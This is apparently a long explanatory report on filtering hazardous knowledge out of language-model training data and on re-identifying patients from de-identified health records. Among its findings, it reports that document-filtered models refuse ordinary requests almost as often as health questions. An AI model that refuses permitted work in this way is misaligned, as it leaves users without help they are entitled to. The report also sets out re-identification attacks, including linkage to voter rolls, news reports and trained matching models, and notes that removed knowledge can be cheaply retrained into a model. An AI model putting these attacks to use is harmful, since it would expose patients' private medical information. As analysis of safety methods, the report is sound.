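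Both filters became more effective as the models grew. All the models got better at predicting medical text with size, but the filtered ones improved more slowly than the unfiltered ones and fell further behind. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same widening gap when they removed fields such as cybersecurity and nuclear physics from models with up to 5 billion weights. They suggest that small models improve mainly by learning general features of language, which they can learn equally well from harmless text, while larger models gain more from specialist knowledge and so lose more when it is missing.

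Filtering loses much of its benefit when it starts partway through training. When Rathi and Radford began filtering 40% of the way through, it was about ten times less effective than filtering from the start.

### What happens when the labels are wrong

Rathi and Radford then randomly relabeled some medical tokens as harmless and some harmless tokens as medical, and trained models of up to 521 million weights using the corrupted labels. The first small increases in error made the filter much weaker. Further increases mattered less, presumably because the filter had little effect left to lose. Before any corruption, the classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens, so a more accurate classifier might have suppressed medical knowledge further.

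This sensitivity seems to conflict with the evidence that models often fail to learn rare facts, but the two kinds of experiment probably measure different things. Rathi and Radford measured how well a model predicted medical text in general, much of which consists of common terms and familiar statements. A random 2% of the text in a large field still contains these terms and statements thousands of times, but a detail that appears in only 50 papers would survive in about one of them.

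Random misses can therefore teach a model the basics of a field while leaving out most of its rare details. This may be how GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned basic French from the French sentences in a few of its English training documents. If the danger lies mainly in rare details, random misses are less worrying than the test with corrupted labels suggests.

Real labelling errors are rarely spread so evenly, and a test with random errors can't show what a model would learn if the labels missed a whole branch of a field. Rathi and Radford could partly make up for poor labels by removing more text, but doing so also reduced the model's harmless knowledge somewhat.

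Rathi and Radford also warn that the favourable trend with model size might reverse. A large enough model might learn a dangerous capability from the few samples that slip through, or from a few examples that a user supplies. *DETER* also cautions that a model can keep learning an unwanted field even when developers select the data with sophisticated methods. Gu and colleagues' falling threshold makes the warning about larger models more plausible. The largest filtered models in these experiments had between 5 and 7 billion weights, and Rathi and Radford call for tests on larger ones.

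### Confining the knowledge to a removable part

A developer can also train on the unwanted text, confine what the model learns from it to one part of the network, and then delete that part. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a version of this method, partly because complete labels for harmful material are hard to obtain.

Shilov and colleagues reserve a small part of each layer for the unwanted field. Training then depends on the label:

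1. Text labelled as unwanted changes only the reserved weights.
2. Text confidently labelled as harmless trains the rest of the network while the reserved weights are switched off.
3. Uncertain text trains the whole network in the usual way.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

Documents that the labels miss end up in the uncertain group. But the reserved part of the model has already begun to specialise in the unwanted field, so these documents mostly change that part too. Deleting it then removes much of what the model learned from them.

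Shilov and colleagues first tried to remove Spanish from a model with 64 million weights that they had trained on English and Spanish children's stories. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the removal, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on about 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. An ordinary filter would have had to catch about 99.9% of the Spanish text to do as well.

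This leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% even when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabeled, and it was lower in larger models. But Spanish is an easier case than hazardous biology, because its vocabulary differs so much from English, while hazardous biology shares most of its vocabulary with ordinary biology.

In a harder test, Shilov and colleagues tried to remove knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. They relied on Wikipedia's topic classifier, which labels whole articles, so biology inside an article on medicine or chemistry went unlabelled. Their method still suppressed biology more than a filter that deleted all the articles on biology, medicine, chemistry and the environment. It needed about 5% to 6% more computing for the same general performance.

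Roland and colleagues add a separate removable module for each field. This lets a developer offer several versions from a single training run, for example one with virology for approved laboratories and one without it for everyone else. When half of the training data had no labels, a model trained with ordinary filtering still made predictions in the removed field as good as those of an unfiltered model given 85% of the training. With the modules, that share fell to 60%.

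A filter that misses half of a field therefore achieves very little, and the modules do clearly better. The remaining 0.60 partly reflects general language skill, which helps a model predict technical text even without specialist knowledge. In a simpler test on children's stories, where every label was correct, ordinary filtering still left a score of 0.65 on one removed topic.

No one has shown that either method works in the largest commercial models. Roland and colleagues say that putting theirs into production would take significant effort, and that they don't know how later training would affect the separation. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies a related technique to models with up to 32 billion weights, but to control what the models learn after pretraining.

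It is also unclear how well these methods handle misses that come in groups. In the tests on Spanish and on half-labelled data, the missing labels were spread across the field, so most unlabelled documents resembled labelled ones. If nobody labels any of the hazardous text in one language, the reserved part may never specialise in that text. This is a real concern because Gaber and colleagues' models hardly shared facts between languages. A developer could check by withholding every label for one language, deleting the reserved part after training, and asking the questions in that language.

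## What is lost when a filter is set to catch nearly everything?

A developer who worries about missing hazardous documents can always remove more text. A filter that deletes the whole corpus has perfect recall, so a recall figure means little unless it comes with a measure of how much precision the developer gave up. Most of the loss falls on the sciences closest to the hazardous topic, where general tests of a model are poor at detecting it.

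### The price of the last few misses

Take the earlier example of 100,000 documents, 1,000 of them hazardous, and suppose that a classifier gives each document a score from 0 to 1. The developer picks a threshold and deletes everything that scores at least that much. With invented but plausible numbers, lowering the threshold might do this:

| Threshold | Hazardous removed | Harmless removed | Recall | Precision | Harmless lost per extra hazardous document |
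|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 700 | 100 | 70% | 88% | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 900 | 400 | 90% | 69% | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 980 | 1,020 | 98% | 49% | 8 |
| 0.01 | 998 | 8,000 | 99.8% | 11% | 388 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100% | 1% | 45,500 |

Every row uses the same classifier. Raising recall from 90% to 98% removes about eight more harmless documents for each additional hazardous one, while catching the next 18 hazardous documents removes nearly 7,000 more harmless ones.

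The filter first removes the harmless documents that most resemble hazardous ones. Suppose the corpus includes 2,000 harmless virology papers, and these make up 900 of the 1,020 harmless documents removed at a threshold of 0.1. The filter would then remove 1% of all harmless documents but 45% of the harmless virology papers.

### Facts that disappear from clinical notes

Hospitals have the same problem with over-redaction, the removal of words that identify nobody. In the Texas cancer notes, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had nearly the same recall, but Palacios and colleagues counted 3,251 of Kimi's removals as wrong and 679 of Sonnet's. Some of these were real identifiers that the annotators missed. The Greek system *Morpheus* destroyed or altered 2.8% of the 6,747 clinical items that its testers marked to be kept.

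Some of this loss is avoidable. When Palacios and colleagues expanded the prompt with local identifiers and examples of text to keep, the precision of GPT-oss-120B rose from 20% to 92%. Training on local notes can also help. *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data* (2026) reports that, on primary-care notes, OpenAI's detector redacted 11.5% of the characters that identified nobody, while a locally trained detector redacted 0.3%.

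Precision treats every wrongly removed word alike, although losing "the" matters much less than losing a drug name. Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues (2025), in *Not What the Doctor Ordered*, measured the difference on 204 referral letters from Alberta and 2,000 American discharge summaries. For each system they drew 500 wrong removals at random, and a computer scientist and a physician judged whether each had changed the clinical content. Multiplying that share by the system's total number of wrong removals gives a rough estimate of the damage per document:

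| System and notes | Recall | Precision | Wrong removals that changed clinical content | Clinical changes per document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, letters | 99% | 75% | 18% | about 2 |
| ClinicalBERT with Presidio, letters | 96% | 19% | 3% | about 4 |
| Llama 3.3, summaries | 94% | 73% | 50% | about 13 |
| ClinicalBERT, summaries | 95% | 89% | 53% | about 4 |
| Deidentify, summaries | 83% | 79% | 89% | about 14 |

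On the letters, the combined system made twelve times as many wrong removals as Llama but did only about twice as much clinical damage, because most of what it removed was unimportant. Deidentify had the lowest recall on the summaries and did the most damage, so accepting low recall doesn't necessarily give a hospital better notes. Physicians rated 68% to 87% of the clinical changes as serious.

Aghakasiri and colleagues also tested an automatic measure of clinical loss, which compares the diagnosis codes that a model predicts from a note before and after cleaning. On the letters, its scores tended to run opposite to the human judgements, with a correlation of −0.34. Removing a patient's history or occupation can affect treatment without changing the predicted diagnosis. Using a language model to assess whether each passage had lost clinical meaning worked much better, with a correlation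 of 0.78, though this test used only ten letters.

Zambare and colleagues warn that over-redaction can defeat the purpose of de-identification, which is to make notes available for research. The damage depends partly on how the software hides what it flags. If it replaces a drug name with an invented surname, the rest of the sentence stays intact. If it deletes every sentence with a flagged word, the diagnosis in "82-year-old man with Alzheimer's" is lost along with the age. Software trained on cleaned notes to find diseases and drugs can often tolerate moderate over-redaction by replacement, but deletion harms it much more. A study that counts patients on one particular drug would tolerate less over-redaction by either method.

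### Damage to neighbouring biology

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford varied a filtering threshold in the same way on real pretraining text. They set their filters to remove between 3% and 50% of all tokens, trained a model with 521 million weights on each filtered version, and tested how well each model predicted medical and biology papers. They included biology because it is so close to medicine that an imprecise filter should damage it first.

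Stricter filter settings made the models worse at predicting medical text, but also worse at everything else. When both methods reduced the models' ability to predict medical text equally, filtering single tokens harmed biology less than filtering whole documents. At the usual threshold, the largest token-filtered models lost a little accuracy on biology questions and none on other subjects.

Strict filtering harmed larger models less than smaller ones. A very strict filter removes almost all the medical text but leaves some of the biology, and a larger model can learn more from what is left. A developer with enough computing power can therefore recover part of the loss by training a larger model.

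Imprecise filtering can also make a model refuse harmless requests. Rathi and Radford trained their filtered models to decline health questions and answer everything else. The model with document filtering declined ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. The model with the stricter form of token filtering declined health questions twice as often as an unfiltered model did, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. But the filtered models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease, so it would be hard to train one to discuss neurology and refuse questions about infectious disease.

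*DETER* found a drawback to narrower targeting when it tested a related method, which trains a model against medical text instead of just deleting it. Targeting only the medical tokens in a document did less damage to the model's knowledge of biology, but it also made the safeguard easier to undo.

### What general benchmarks would not notice

O'Brien and colleagues found in *Deep Ignorance* that the strong filter lowered the average score on four general tests only from 56.1% to 55.5%. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, the score fell from 44.9% to 43.2%.

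These averages could hide a large loss in one field. If a model's score in one MMLU subject fell from 45% to chance, its average over all 57 subjects would fall by only about a third of a point. Changes unrelated to biology can easily be larger than that. The model trained with the weak filter scored seven points higher than the unfiltered model on a test of predicting the last word of a passage, which added nearly two points to its four-test average.

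The team scored biology separately, but only at high-school and college level. It left virology and medical genomics out of its measures of harmless knowledge because they overlap with the questions about hazardous topics. Leaving them out makes sense if the aim is to show that unrelated knowledge survived, but it means that nobody measured the loss in the fields where it was probably greatest.

The blocklist includes "inactivated vaccine", "memory B cells", "virological surveillance" and the name of an HIV drug. A page explaining how an inactivated vaccine produces memory B cells contains two of these terms, so the strong filter would delete it. Even the classifier removed documents such as a study of blood cells from hepatitis B patients, a review of possible infectious causes of Crohn's disease and an encyclopedia article on combining antibiotics.

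A filtered model may therefore be worse at explaining a vaccine schedule or helping a health department interpret an outbreak, though it may have learned enough from the remaining text to do both well. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that removing so much data could have effects that standard benchmarks don't cover. A developer could test this fairly cheaply by having vaccine researchers and public health staff write questions from their own work, then comparing the filtered and unfiltered models' answers.

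### Censorship and unequal losses

The people who choose what to remove may also have bad motives. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that techniques for making AI safe are equally useful for censorship, because they work the same way whether the unwanted text describes a weapon or a massacre. They consider pretraining filtering the most expensive form of control but also the deepest, since a model can't repeat what it never learned unless someone supplies it later.

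The main example is China. According to a 2024 *Financial Times* report, Chinese companies remove politically "problematic" text before training and build keyword lists to find it. The effects of censorship can also spread unintentionally. Western models give somewhat censored answers when users write in Simplified Chinese, because much of the available Chinese text has already been through state censorship.

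Censors already have keyword lists and state-made training sets, and they would keep them if safety filtering ended. Better classifiers could still help them. Ball and Hackemann point out that keywords are enough to remove a particular event, but removing a viewpoint takes a model that can recognise it. They don't want safety research to stop. They count filtering as misuse when it violates internationally recognised human rights, or when it serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users.

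Removing instructions for making a weapon is not misuse by that definition, but the boundary can be unclear. One WMDP biology question is about why historians find it hard to tell natural epidemics from deliberate attacks. A filter that lowers a model's scores on such questions may remove history along with dangerous biology.

Filters may also remove more of some groups' writing than others'. O'Brien and colleagues list cultural bias in content moderation among the known difficulties of filtering. This concern comes mainly from filters for toxic language, since a word can be an insult in one community and ordinary speech in another. A list of scientific terms is less likely to single out a dialect, but it could remove more health information for people with HIV or dengue than for people with arthritis. Text in other languages is also at risk, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect their English-only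 classifier wrongly flagged translation exercises, such as one that mentioned drought monitoring. Nobody seems to have measured either effect for filters that target hazardous knowledge.

### Narrow targets, published criteria and vetted access

The simplest reply to these objections is to remove less. When O'Brien and colleagues used the classifier as well as the blocklist throughout training, their model scored 25.7% on the completion test and 35.3% on multiple choice. Both scores are within the margin of error of those for the model trained with the strong filter, so the strong filter's extra deletions had no measurable safety benefit. O'Brien and colleagues think better precision is an achievable engineering goal.

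Developers could also publish their criteria. Ball and Hackemann recommend giving at least independent auditors access to training data and policies, and they want standard tests for suppressed information that work without the developer's cooperation. Publishing everything a filter removed would give attackers a convenient source of hazardous information. O'Brien and colleagues published their code and a sample of the blocklist but withheld the removed documents. A list of the topics removed, with the reason for each, would reveal much less, and it would let outsiders notice if a political subject appeared on it.

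Vetted users could have separate access to the material filtered out of the public model. Rathi and Radford suggest offering a filtered model to everyone and a complete one to trusted users. They think a developer could produce the complete version fairly efficiently by training the filtered model on the missing material. O'Brien and colleagues suggest connecting the filtered model to a restricted database for trusted users. Both arrangements require the developer to keep control of the complete model or the database. Small laboratories and health agencies would also have to prove that they deserve access.

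In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) propose keeping the knowledge in the model. They put a marker before hazardous sentences during further training, then taught the model to answer hazardous questions when the marker was present and refuse them when it was absent. In a test without answer options, the model answered 29.5% of ordinary virology questions correctly, down from 34.3% before the training. Plain refusal training lowered the figure to 21.7%. But the model trained with markers still refused 30% of those harmless questions, and choosing which sentences to mark involves the same trade-off between recall and precision. The method also assumes that users never get the weights, so it can't replace filtering for models that anyone can download.

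### Which fields allow a clean cut?

So far, filters have most cleanly separated hazardous knowledge from the rest in models that learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion weights. Predictions for other proteins stayed practically the same. As the models grew, the filtered ones improved 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, and 99% as much for other proteins.

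Databases already label proteins by the organism they come from, which makes this kind of filtering much easier than judging a web page. Even so, Maiwald and colleagues separated viruses from the rest of biology without separating dangerous virology from useful virology. Most of the loss in predicting viral sequences was for viruses that infect humans but are not pathogens of concern, especially retroviruses, the family that includes HIV.

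That second separation looks very difficult in ordinary text. Lee and colleagues compared how a language model represents ordinary virology questions and questions about hazardous topics. When they reduced the representations to two dimensions, 43% of the ordinary questions fell inside the region that held 90% of the hazardous ones. Two dimensions can make groups look more mixed than they are, but the model also refused 97 of the 166 ordinary virology questions after plain refusal training.

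Medicine as a whole is easier to remove. Rathi and Radford did so with only slight damage to the model's knowledge of biology. There seem to be no comparable measurements of how much knowledge of chemical and nuclear weapons overlaps with ordinary science. A filter is most likely to remove dangerous details without removing much else when they appear in a small set of specialised documents and have their own vocabulary. Research on how viruses spread and change doesn't meet those conditions, because vaccine developers and health agencies need much of the same knowledge. A developer who filters this research with very high recall will probably lose some of the science used to control epidemics.

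## How often are patients re-identified from records that passed the filter?

Re-identification was rare in the few published tests on health records de-identified to a recognised standard. In the best-known test, researchers correctly named 2 of 15,000 patients, but they used only basic facts such as age and sex. In one small study, researchers with better outside information named a quarter of the people. Nobody knows how often re-identification happens outside research.

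### Two routes to a name

The simplest way to re-identify a patient is through a direct identifier that the filter missed, but one isn't always enough, because people can share a name. *Evaluating Common De-Identification Heuristics for Personal Health Information* (El Emam, Jabbouri and colleagues, 2006) reports 298 entries for "John Smith" in Ontario's telephone directory.

The other route works even if the filter made no mistakes, because it relies on indirect identifiers that the filter wasn't set to remove. Occasionally these are enough by themselves, but usually the attacker also needs a source that links names to some of the same details, such as a voter roll, a professional register or their own knowledge of friends and colleagues. People missing from that source can't be matched this way.

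A match can also be wrong. Barth-Jones (2020), in *Informing the Public*, explains that an exact match is certain only when the record is unique in both the released data and the whole population. Suppose a hospital file contains one 75-year-old woman from a town where 40 such women live. An attacker who finds only one of the 40 on an incomplete list may think the match is certain, but the record could belong to any of them.

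Free text contains details that a table would not. Ford and colleagues describe a study of a year's discharge summaries from three Edinburgh hospitals. Facts such as a divorce or the ages of a patient's children did not identify anyone on their own, but the risk of identification grew when several records belonged to the same patient.

### The governor and the voter roll

In 1997 Massachusetts was about to share medical data on state employees widely, according to the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney's *Only You, Your Doctor, and Many Others May Know* (2015). The file had no names or addresses, but it kept each person's date of birth, sex and five-digit postal code. Sweeney multiplied 365 birthdays by two sexes and 78 years of age to get 56,940 possible combinations of birth date and sex. An average postal code had only about 25,000 residents, so most people's combination would be unique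 within their postal code.

Sweeney bought the Cambridge voter list, which had 54,805 names, for $20 and looked up the governor of Massachusetts, William Weld. His combination of ZIP code, birth date and sex was unique in both the voter list and the medical data, so she could identify his medical record. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, cite Sweeney's later estimate that the same three details uniquely identify 87% of Americans.

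Barth-Jones has objected that voter rolls usually miss about 30% of the people in an area, according to Praxagora's *Assessing the real risks of re-identifying patient data*. That would be 7,500 people in a postal code with 25,000 residents. If combinations were evenly spread, the chance that at least one of the 7,500 shared a given voter's combination would be about 12%. This is a fair reason to doubt any single match, but most matches would still be correct.

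The Weld case influenced the American privacy rules, and Safe Harbor now bans exact birth dates and full postal codes.

### Hospital patients in the news

States that collect hospital data don't have to follow those rules. Washington State sold a file of 648,384 hospital stays from 2011 for $50. It left out names but included each patient's sex, postal code, age in years and months, hospital, month of discharge and diagnoses. Sweeney searched local news reports for people who had gone to hospital, mostly after road accidents, and found 81 whose stays should have been in the file. Public records supplied their birth dates and postal codes. A program then looked for stays that fitted everything known about each person:

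| Stays that fitted | People |
|---|---|
| Exactly one | 35 |
| Two | 10 |
| Three or more | 11 |
| None | 25 |

A journalist reached eight of the 35 people with a single match, and all eight confirmed that the record was theirs. This is encouraging for the method, but the sample is small. If only 69% of the matches were correct, all eight would still be correct about one time in twenty.

Sweeney also hired a temporary worker with no training in computing or medicine and gave her five cases that the program couldn't match without dropping some details. The worker solved all five in two working days, using free information on the internet. Ten of the 35 matched records included sensitive information, such as drug dependency or a venereal disease, even though most of the patients were in hospital because of an accident.

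Yoo, Thaler and colleagues (2018), in *Risks to Patient Privacy*, repeated the attack in two states that released less detail about age. They matched 69 of 244 people in Maine and 16 of 47 in Vermont, although the steps they describe for Maine add up to only 61. They then cut the data down to imitate Safe Harbor and still matched 8 people in Maine and 5 in Vermont. They didn't contact any patients to confirm these matches. Their Maine version was also a little weaker than Safe Harbor, because it still identified seven cities, which the standard doesn't allow.

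### Two patients in 15,000

*A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2011) searched for every published attack that had actually re-identified people and found 14, six of them on health data. The average success rate was 26% overall and 34% for health data, but the 95% confidence interval for health data ran from 0% to 74%.

These averages are high largely because of small databases. One attacker identified 18 of 20 people and another 79% of 550. Together, the five health attacks with a known number of records identified about 457 people out of 154,080, or 0.3%. That figure isn't a good forecast either, because 135,000 of the records come from the Weld case, in which Sweeney was looking for only one person.

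Only two of the 14 attacks were on data that met an existing standard, and one of those was on health data. The US health department commissioned that attack to test Safe Harbor. The researchers correctly identified 2 of 15,000 records, or 0.013%. With only two successes, the 95% interval is wide, from about 0.002% to 0.05%.

Sweeney objects that this study only repeated the Weld attack on data that no longer contained the information the attack needed, because the rules had already removed it. A different strategy might have worked better. *Re-identification Risks in HIPAA Safe Harbor Data* supports this objection by reporting an attack that used housing characteristics, as well as age and sex, to identify participants in an environmental health study. When the data included exact birth years, which Safe Harbor permits, the attack correctly named 8 of 32 participants from one Californian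 neighbourhood.

Both sides have interests in this dispute. El Emam, Jonker and colleagues disclosed four years later, in *Correction* (2015), that El Emam had founded a company, Privacy Analytics, and that all four authors consulted on de-identification. Sweeney edits the journal that published the Washington study, though she took no part in its review. The 0.013% figure is a sound measurement of one weak attack, but it is little evidence of what a stronger one would achieve.

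### Why the rates differ so much

| Records | Met Safe Harbor? | Outside information | Matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington hospital stays | No | News reports and public records | 35 of 81 |
| Maine hospital stays | No | News reports | 69 of 244 |
| Maine, cut down | Nearly | News reports | 8 of 244 |
| Vermont emergency visits | No | News reports | 16 of 47 |
| Vermont, cut down | Nearly | News reports | 5 of 47 |
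| Health department test | Yes | Basic demographic facts | 2 of 15,000 |
| Environmental health study | Yes | Demographic and housing facts | 8 of 32 |

Removing detail clearly helps. In Maine, it cut the matches by almost nine-tenths when the same attackers used the same news reports. But the environmental study shows that compliant data can still be easy to match if the attacker has information about the remaining fields.

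The denominator matters just as much. Sweeney's 43% is the share of people in the news whom the program could match. The same 35 matches are only 0.005% of all hospital stays in the file, which is lower than the rate in the Safe Harbor test. The 43% is the relevant figure for a patient whose accident was in the newspaper, but the risk from this attack is much smaller for patients nobody has written about.

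Outside information is also easier to find for some people than for others. El Emam, Jabbouri and colleagues could not build a list of Ontario's whole population from public sources, partly because of Canadian privacy laws. They did build lists of doctors and lawyers, whose professional bodies publish their members' names. A hospital file could therefore be risky for a surgeon whose record is in it, even if it is fairly safe for most patients.

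Finally, the chance of re-identification is the chance that someone attempts it multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds. In a published experiment, an attempt is certain. In ordinary life, an attempt may be very unlikely, and El Emam and colleagues expect it to be even less likely for data that looks hard to attack. *No silver bullet*, a critique of de-identification, considers only whether the method can resist a determined adversary. Much of the disagreement about whether de-identification "works" comes from confusing that question with the average risk to a patient.

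### Locked rooms and missing reports

Ford and colleagues argue that the risk from clinical text is very low when researchers can use it only in a secure data environment, which they compare to a reference library. Approved researchers read the notes on the hospital's or data provider's own system, and staff check what they take out. The rules also bar them from bringing in another dataset, so they can't run the Washington attack on thousands of patients. An attacker would first need an approved project, training and a trusted employer.

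This is a strong argument, because the environment removes the second dataset that the attacks needed. It applies less well to curiosity about one person than to large-scale matching, because a researcher who happens to read a neighbour's notes can recognise the neighbour without a second dataset. One of Ford's co-authors also works for Akrivia Health, which runs such an environment.

Ford and colleagues add that they know of no British case in which sharing health data led to re-identification or harm. They also cite an American study that found no case of either from 2019 to 2021, when hackers and leaks exposed more than 90 million health records. The American result is hard to take as reassurance, because most of those records came from internal hospital servers and emails and were not specifically anonymised for research. A search that found no harm even among such records probably can't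 detect harm very well.

Cases might go unreported for several reasons. Sweeney notes that most patients don't know that state hospital files exist, so a person who lost a job or a loan because of one would be unlikely to trace the loss to the file. A successful attacker also has good reason to keep quiet. El Emam and colleagues repeat an anecdote about a banker who used loan applications to find borrowers in a cancer registry.

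Even researchers have struggled to report what they found. An Illinois court accepted that Sweeney had identified children in a cancer registry, then ordered her method sealed. More than 20 academic publications rejected her work on the Weld case. Yoo and colleagues add that data-use agreements often ban re-identification, which discourages honest buyers from reporting a weakness but may not stop a company that profits from linking records. The lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence that data sold to the public is safe. The argument for secure environments is stronger because it doesn't depend on anyone reporting an attack.

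### Multiplying the risks

Scaiano, Middleton and colleagues (2016), in *A unified framework for evaluating the risk of re-identification*, proposed a way to turn a filter's misses into a probability of re-identification. Ford and colleagues built on it for notes in which software has replaced the real identifiers with invented ones:

risk = chance of a leak × chance that an attacker recognises the leak × chance that an attacker reaches the data

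They put the first factor at roughly 1% to 3%, from the recall of the best systems, and the other two close to zero. The numbers below are invented, but they show how the product behaves for a million notes:

| Setting | Leak | Recognised | Reached | Notes exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public, identifiers blanked out | 2% | 100% | 100% | 20,000 |
| Public, invented names | 2% | 5% | 100% | 1,000 |
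| Secure environment, invented names | 2% | 5% | 1% | 10 |

The last two factors reduce the risk 2,000-fold, far more than any recent improvement in recall. An exposed note also doesn't always identify the patient, since the filter may have missed only a first name like "James".

The first factor is probably too low, though, because it is based on identifiers instead of notes. In the Texas cancer notes, the model with the highest recall still missed at least one identifier in about 40% of notes. Using 40% instead of 2% multiplies every result in the last column by 20, so the secure environment would expose 200 notes.

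The average also doesn't show that the harm would come from one rare, serious breach, because attackers don't get into a secure environment separately for each note. In the bottom row, the average of 10 reflects a 99% chance that no attacker gets in and a 1% chance that one does and can recognise leaks in 1,000 notes.

A bigger problem is that this product has no term for indirect identifiers. Washington's file contained no patient names, so its chance of leaking one was zero, but Sweeney still matched 35 people. CHEO Research Institute, where some of the original work took place, says Scaiano's framework has separate thresholds for direct and indirect identifiers. Anyone who uses the short version needs to estimate the indirect risk separately.

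### Hiding a real name among invented ones

Software can replace the names it finds with invented ones, so that a reader can't easily tell which real names it missed. Researchers call this "hiding in plain sight". If the software used black bars instead, any name still visible would have to be real. *The Stanford Medicine data science ecosystem for clinical and translational research* describes Stanford's routine use of invented replacements for names, places and addresses.

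Ford and colleagues cite two studies that found it nearly impossible for readers to pick out the real identifiers, even for clinicians looking at their own altered notes. These results justify a low second factor for a person reading a note, but a program that compares thousands of notes for odd patterns could do better.

The way software replaces patient names affects how easy it is to spot a name it missed. *A Markov Chain Replacement Strategy for Surrogate Identifiers* (2025) compares several strategies at miss rates between 0.1% and 5%. With consistent replacement, every mention of a patient called Ortega becomes, say, Baker. If the software misses one mention out of ten, the note has nine Bakers and one Ortega, and the real name stands out. With random replacement, each mention gets a different invented name, so the missed Ortega looks like the rest.

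If a note mentions the patient's name ten times and the software misses 1% of mentions independently, the real name survives at least once in 9.6% of such notes. Replacing the other mentions with the same fake name would expose the real name in nearly all of those notes. Under random replacement, the real name would stand out only if it appeared at least twice, which happens in 0.4% of notes. Real misses tend to cluster, so the true share would be higher than 0.4%. Random replacement also makes a note confusing to read, because the patient's name seems to change from one sentence to the next.

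Stanford's replacement names match the gender of the original name but not its ethnicity, so if a note mentions the patient's country of birth or language, a name that fits may be more likely to be the real one. Replacing names also doesn't hide an unusual accident or a rare disease.

### What language models have changed

The Washington attack needed data in a table, but language models can look for the same clues in ordinary sentences. In *DIRI*, Morris, Campion and colleagues (2024) trained two small models to match redacted notes from a New York hospital to a database of several thousand heart-failure patients. One model turned each note into a list of numbers, and the other did the same for each patient's details, such as birth date, address and sex. Training adjusted both models until a note's numbers were close to those of the right patient.

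With almost nothing removed, the system picked the right patient for about 90% of notes. After the best of three de-identification tools masked what it found, the system still did so for 9%. A random guess would have been right far less than 1% of the time.

The 9% overstates the risk to a typical note because Morris and colleagues chose notes with many identifying details near the beginning. Accuracy had been only 5% when they used each patient's first note, apparently before any serious masking. The tool may also have missed some direct identifiers, so the 9% could include patients identified from those as well as from the remaining details. An attacker would also have trouble knowing which matches to trust, because the system sometimes gave a wrong patient a probability of 95% or more.

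Jiang and colleagues used Philter to clean 222,949 notes from 170,283 patients at another New York hospital. They then trained a language model to guess six facts about each note: the patient's sex, borough and type of insurance, whether the patient's area was rich or poor, and the month and year of the note. Finally, they picked one patient at random from those who matched the guesses. If that group has 100 people and includes the right patient a third of the time, for example, the attack succeeds about 0.33% of the time.

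The best re-identification rate was 0.34%, about 37 times the 0.0091% achieved by always guessing the most common answers. The model predicted patients' sex with over 99.7% accuracy. It could also infer something about which borough a patient lived in from the diagnosis alone, scoring 58.6 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. It scored 78.4 from the cleaned note and 82.8 from the original.

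Jiang and colleagues conclude that most of the risk comes from content that the law allows hospitals to share. The diagnosis test supports the claim that medical content reveals patients' identities. The score of 78.4 is weaker evidence because earlier tests showed that Philter misses some identifiers.

Their attacker also had a complete list of the hospital's patients that included when each note was written, information no voter roll contains. They apply the 0.34% rate to America's 278 million city dwellers and warn that over 800,000 people could be exposed. This extrapolation goes too far because many more people on a much longer list would fit the same six guesses, which would lower the chance of picking the right one.

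Both attacks had to be trained on real notes already linked to patients, although Jiang and colleagues' attack beat random guessing with only 1,000 examples. The most plausible attackers are therefore insiders and people with stolen records. However, both studies used models with between 110 million and about 240 million weights, which is small by current standards, and neither tested a large model that can search the web. Sweeney's temporary worker spent two days on five patients, and such a model could plausibly do similar searches for thousands of notes. Ford and colleagues point out that an intruder can look for unusual details in only one person's record at a time, but that limit would then protect patients much less.

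### An estimate with a date on it

These results don't show that the risk under Safe Harbor rose from 0.013% in 2011 to 0.34% in 2026, because the two attackers started with different information and counted success differently. The list of 18 categories has stayed much the same, but researchers have kept finding new uses for the information it leaves in records.

Morris and colleagues compare de-identification to encryption, which is secure only relative to the computing power available to break it. They propose testing a cleaned collection by attacking it. *Evaluating the disclosure risk of anonymized documents via a machine learning-based re-identification* (2024) also uses an attack, because researchers usually estimate this risk from recall alone. Attacking the collection gives a more realistic estimate than recall does, but only for attacks that somebody has thought of. *Proposal of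 a procedure to stratify the reidentification risk of medical data* (2026) bases its risk scores on attacks found in a literature search that ended in November 2024, so the scores can't account for later methods or for successful attacks that nobody published.

The data can also become more revealing. Yoo and colleagues note that newer diagnosis codes, unlike those in their study, record whether an injury was to the left or the right leg. So an old estimate of the re-identification rate may be too low for a new release from the same hospital, even if attackers know no more than before.

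A safety estimate for a pretraining filter needs the same qualifications, including the date and the information, tools and effort the testers allowed the attacker. The developer should repeat the test as those improve. (How easily a model can relearn what a filter removed is a separate question.) Repeating the test is most useful when the developer can still act on a bad result. After Sweeney's study, Washington restricted the detailed file to applicants who passed a review, but earlier buyers presumably still have their copies. A developer who has released a model's weights likewise can't recall the copies people have downloaded.

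## Can a model regain knowledge that was filtered out?

A model can regain filtered knowledge if someone supplies the missing text for it to read or train on. The computing for this training can cost less than $100, so the main obstacle is usually getting suitable data. Models can also work out some facts that no training document states, but there is little evidence that they can rebuild a whole technical field this way.

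### Working it out from what remains

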